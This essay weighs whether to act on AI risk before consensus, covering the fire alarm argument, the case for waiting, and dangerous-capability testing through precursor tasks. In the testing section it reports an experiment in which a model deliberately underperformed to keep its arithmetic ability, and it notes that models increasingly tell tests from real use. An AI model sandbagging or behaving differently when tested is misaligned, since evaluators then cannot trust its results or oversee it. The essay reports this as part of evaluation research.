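Many people want to wait for clearer signs before they spend much effort on the dangers of AI. LeCun, for instance, thinks it is too early to work urgently on controlling superhuman systems. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is the best-known argument against waiting. Yudkowsky's argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly these steps:

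1. A danger can be decades away and still be worth preparing for now.
2. Major inventions look decades away to almost everyone until shortly before they arrive, including most experts.
3. The difficulty of a task with today's tools is a poor guide, because the tools improve.
4. People who say confidently that AGI is far away are not relying on a model that has predicted anything.
5. Every sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute.
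6. So people who wait for a sign that everyone accepts will act too late.

For the first step, Yudkowsky uses an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, nobody would wait thirty years to think about it. Anyone who proposed waiting should at least have a schedule showing which work could start later.

Yudkowsky supports the fourth step with an exchange he had with a panel of well-known AI researchers. They had agreed that AGI was very far off, and he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models passed 80% in 2019, while emptying a dishwasher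 is still difficult for robots. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers who expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people in 44 years, but every *occupation* in 121. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so the answers can't both come from a careful forecast.

The fifth step is about what a success teaches us. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a computer could play great chess without much general intelligence. Somebody can say of any milestone that reaching it didn't take much general intelligence.

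The title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. He predicts that there will be no such signal for AGI before it exists.

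His prediction about embarrassment has not held up well. In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said publicly, without waiting for an AGI to exist, that AI could do significant harm if it became able to escape human control. The rest of the prediction looks better, because people still disagree about how close the danger is and what governments should do.

The encryption warning also shows that an institution can create an alarm that others respond to. The NSA gave no details of the attack, yet Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and others publicly supported the move to new encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. They could respond quickly because the new standards had existed since 2024 and engineers already knew what to install. An alarm about AI would be less useful today, because people have not agreed on how to respond to one.

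The fire alarm argument is a good reason not to wait for everyone to agree. It does not show how likely the danger is or which precautions are worth taking, and it would sound just as convincing if AGI were a century away.

### The case for waiting

The most developed opposing view is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. However quickly new models appear, organisations take years to rearrange their work around them, especially where mistakes can kill people. They also expect early warnings, because a business will not give an AI system an important job until it has done well in less important ones. A system that misunderstands its instructions dangerously should therefore usually fail somewhere harmless first.

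Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe because nobody has a sound way to estimate it. There is no record of similar events, as insurers have for house fires, and no accepted theory to calculate it from. They add that precautions against one future can make another worse. For example, if governments allow only a few companies to build powerful AI, they may reduce the risk from rogue systems but concentrate power and create points where a single failure does great damage.

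This is a serious problem for the expected-loss rule when the precaution is burdensome. It matters less when the burden is small, because a decision-maker only needs to judge whether the probability is above the break-even point. A reporting rule may be worth having whether the probability is 0.1% or 20%, so people can support it without agreeing on the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour government action before a disaster happens, through measures that help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty.

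Their early-warning argument depends on systems behaving in important jobs as they did in minor ones. It is weaker if a system can tell it is being tested, or if a new model gains an ability the old one lacked. The long dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky over whether AI progress will be gradual is relevant here, because small failures give warning only if weaker versions come first and stay in use long enough for people to learn from them.

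In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof can protect the companies that hold the evidence. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades asking for more research while they resisted regulation. The three researchers want governments to require companies to document their systems, assess the risks and report what they find, so that evidence exists when somebody needs it. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science* the same year, put more weight on evidence as the basis for policy, but also want laws that produce it through testing before release and protection for outside researchers.

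So the two sides agree more about what to do now than about how worried to be. They disagree most about measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as limits on which models people may build.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts help to write, calls the general problem the *evidence dilemma*. Its second edition, from February 2026, says that AI abilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. In terms of the company's choice above, the dilemma is hard because nobody knows how much of the loss can still be avoided in a year.

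### Using easier tasks to rule out dangerous ones

AI companies cannot safely test whether a model can help make a biological weapon by letting someone try, so they test it on easier precursor tasks. They look for failure on these tasks before believing that the model is harmless, whereas someone sceptical of a claim of great ability would look for success.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

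| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cyberattacks | Automates complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
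| AI research | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates the research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI first runs automated tests of easier, related skills, having decided in advance what score would be worrying. A model that scores below that is unlikely to have the dangerous ability. If a model reaches that score, the company studies the model more closely, for instance by having experts work with it.

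Failing the easier test is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, while one without it would pass 40% of the time. A pass would raise the chance that the model has the ability to about 21%, and a failure would lower it to about 1%.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the dangerous ability |
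|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.08 | about 1% |
| Passes | 2.4 | about 21% |
| Fails, but a dangerous model would fail 40% of the time | 0.67 | about 7% |

The last row shows how little a failure means when a dangerous model could easily fail too. This can happen when the testers have the order of difficulty wrong. A biology quiz may be easier than laboratory work for a student, but a model could be bad at the quiz and still good at explaining why an experiment went wrong. The easier task has to test something that the dangerous one requires.

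Testers also have to get the model to perform at its best, which they call *elicitation*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. If that had been a test of a dangerous skill, the first score would have been falsely reassuring, and a criminal who kept trying for longer than the testers did might have found the better settings later.

The model must also not underperform on purpose. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test along with documents saying that developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The situation was artificial, but the *International AI Safety Report* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Testers can check for deliberate underperformance by training the model on the task to see whether its score jumps,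 or by looking for signs in its internal activity, but neither method is certain to detect it.

Companies sometimes act before a test gives a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a ratio below 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. But the groups were small and the result was close to the limit, so Anthropic released the model with stricter protections without having established that it needed them. This was sensible by the expected-loss rule, because Anthropic could relax the protections later if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

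### Can any alarming story demand action?

If a claim with a 5% chance of being true can justify action, a frightening enough story might justify it at a far lower probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Anyone can invent a story like that, and someone else can invent the opposite one, in which humanity dies because it stopped building the AI that would have prevented a plague. Whoever tells the most frightening story then gets the most attention, and comparing expected deaths no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

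In the encryption scare, a rumour grew into a specific claim within days. On 26 November 2026 the journal *Nature* ran a headline about a rumour that AI had cracked internet encryption. By that weekend people were saying that RSA-2048 had been broken, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026). The four papers Anthropic published on the Monday described a different attack, which would be far too expensive to use in practice. The US warning two days later did not confirm the rumour either.

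A claimant should therefore have to state a mechanism, a chain of events that others can check for weak links. Shor's algorithm and quantum error correction provide one for codebreaking, but the rumour about RSA-2048 did not. The mechanism should also include measurements of its parts that would show whether the danger is growing or shrinking. In February 2025 the European Space Agency estimated a 2.8% chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. That was a good reason to point telescopes at it, and a week later more measurements of the same kind had lowered the estimate to 0.001%.

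Secrecy makes this harder, since the NSA could hardly publish a working attack. When the evidence is secret, outsiders can ask for a second body to have access to it, as Britain's cybersecurity agency did, and for a date by which someone will explain more.

The remaining protection is to start with precautions that are small or reversible. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce false news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay lasted nine months and OpenAI could have ended it at any time, though many researchers mocked it. Combining old and new encryption also limits the harm from a mistake, because an attacker has to break both.

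A worldwide halt to the development of stronger AI models would have far greater downsides than proposals such as outside testing, incident reports and better sandboxes. It would also be harder to undo, partly because delayed medical treatments can't help people who have already died. Supporters of a halt therefore need to show a higher probability of the loss they want to prevent, or give a much better argument that it will soon be unavoidable. They could make their case easier to judge by naming now the test results that would justify a halt and those that would lead them to drop the idea.
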